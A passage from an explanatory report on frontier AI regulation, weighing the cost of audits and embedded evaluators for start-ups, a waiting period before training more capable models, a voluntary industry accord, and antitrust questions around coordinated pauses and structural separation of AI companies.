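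That objection is reasonable for audits and embedded evaluators. If these cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.03 percent of the developer's revenue in the worked case, but 20 percent of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. The objection is weaker for the waiting period, which doesn't affect a company until it trains a significantly more capable frontier model. Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August, when he told Fortune that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or apply only to cutting-edge models (*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Exemptions protect most small companies, but a start-up would still face the full cost just as it was about to catch up with the leaders. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's proposal, comparing its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth.

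None of this is law yet. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, but in early December VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Antitrust law

Competing companies could also agree to delay their products, but that may look like an illegal restriction on output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes legislation and official guidance that would let developers test models together, share computing power for safety work and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. A September 2026 appeal on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a common pacing framework that outsiders could verify.

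These proposals are meant to get companies to cooperate. They would reduce the pressure from rivals, which could easily be the largest downside of delay in the worked case, but they wouldn't separate any company's research from its products.

Some antitrust scholars do want legal separation in the AI industry, but for a different reason. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, includes structural separation among its remedies for concentrated power in the industry. They worry that a company controlling one layer of the industry, such as cloud computing or the models themselves, can favor its own business in another. A strict separation rule could put ChatGPT and the models behind it in different companies. The model company would still sell access to its models and have launch dates.
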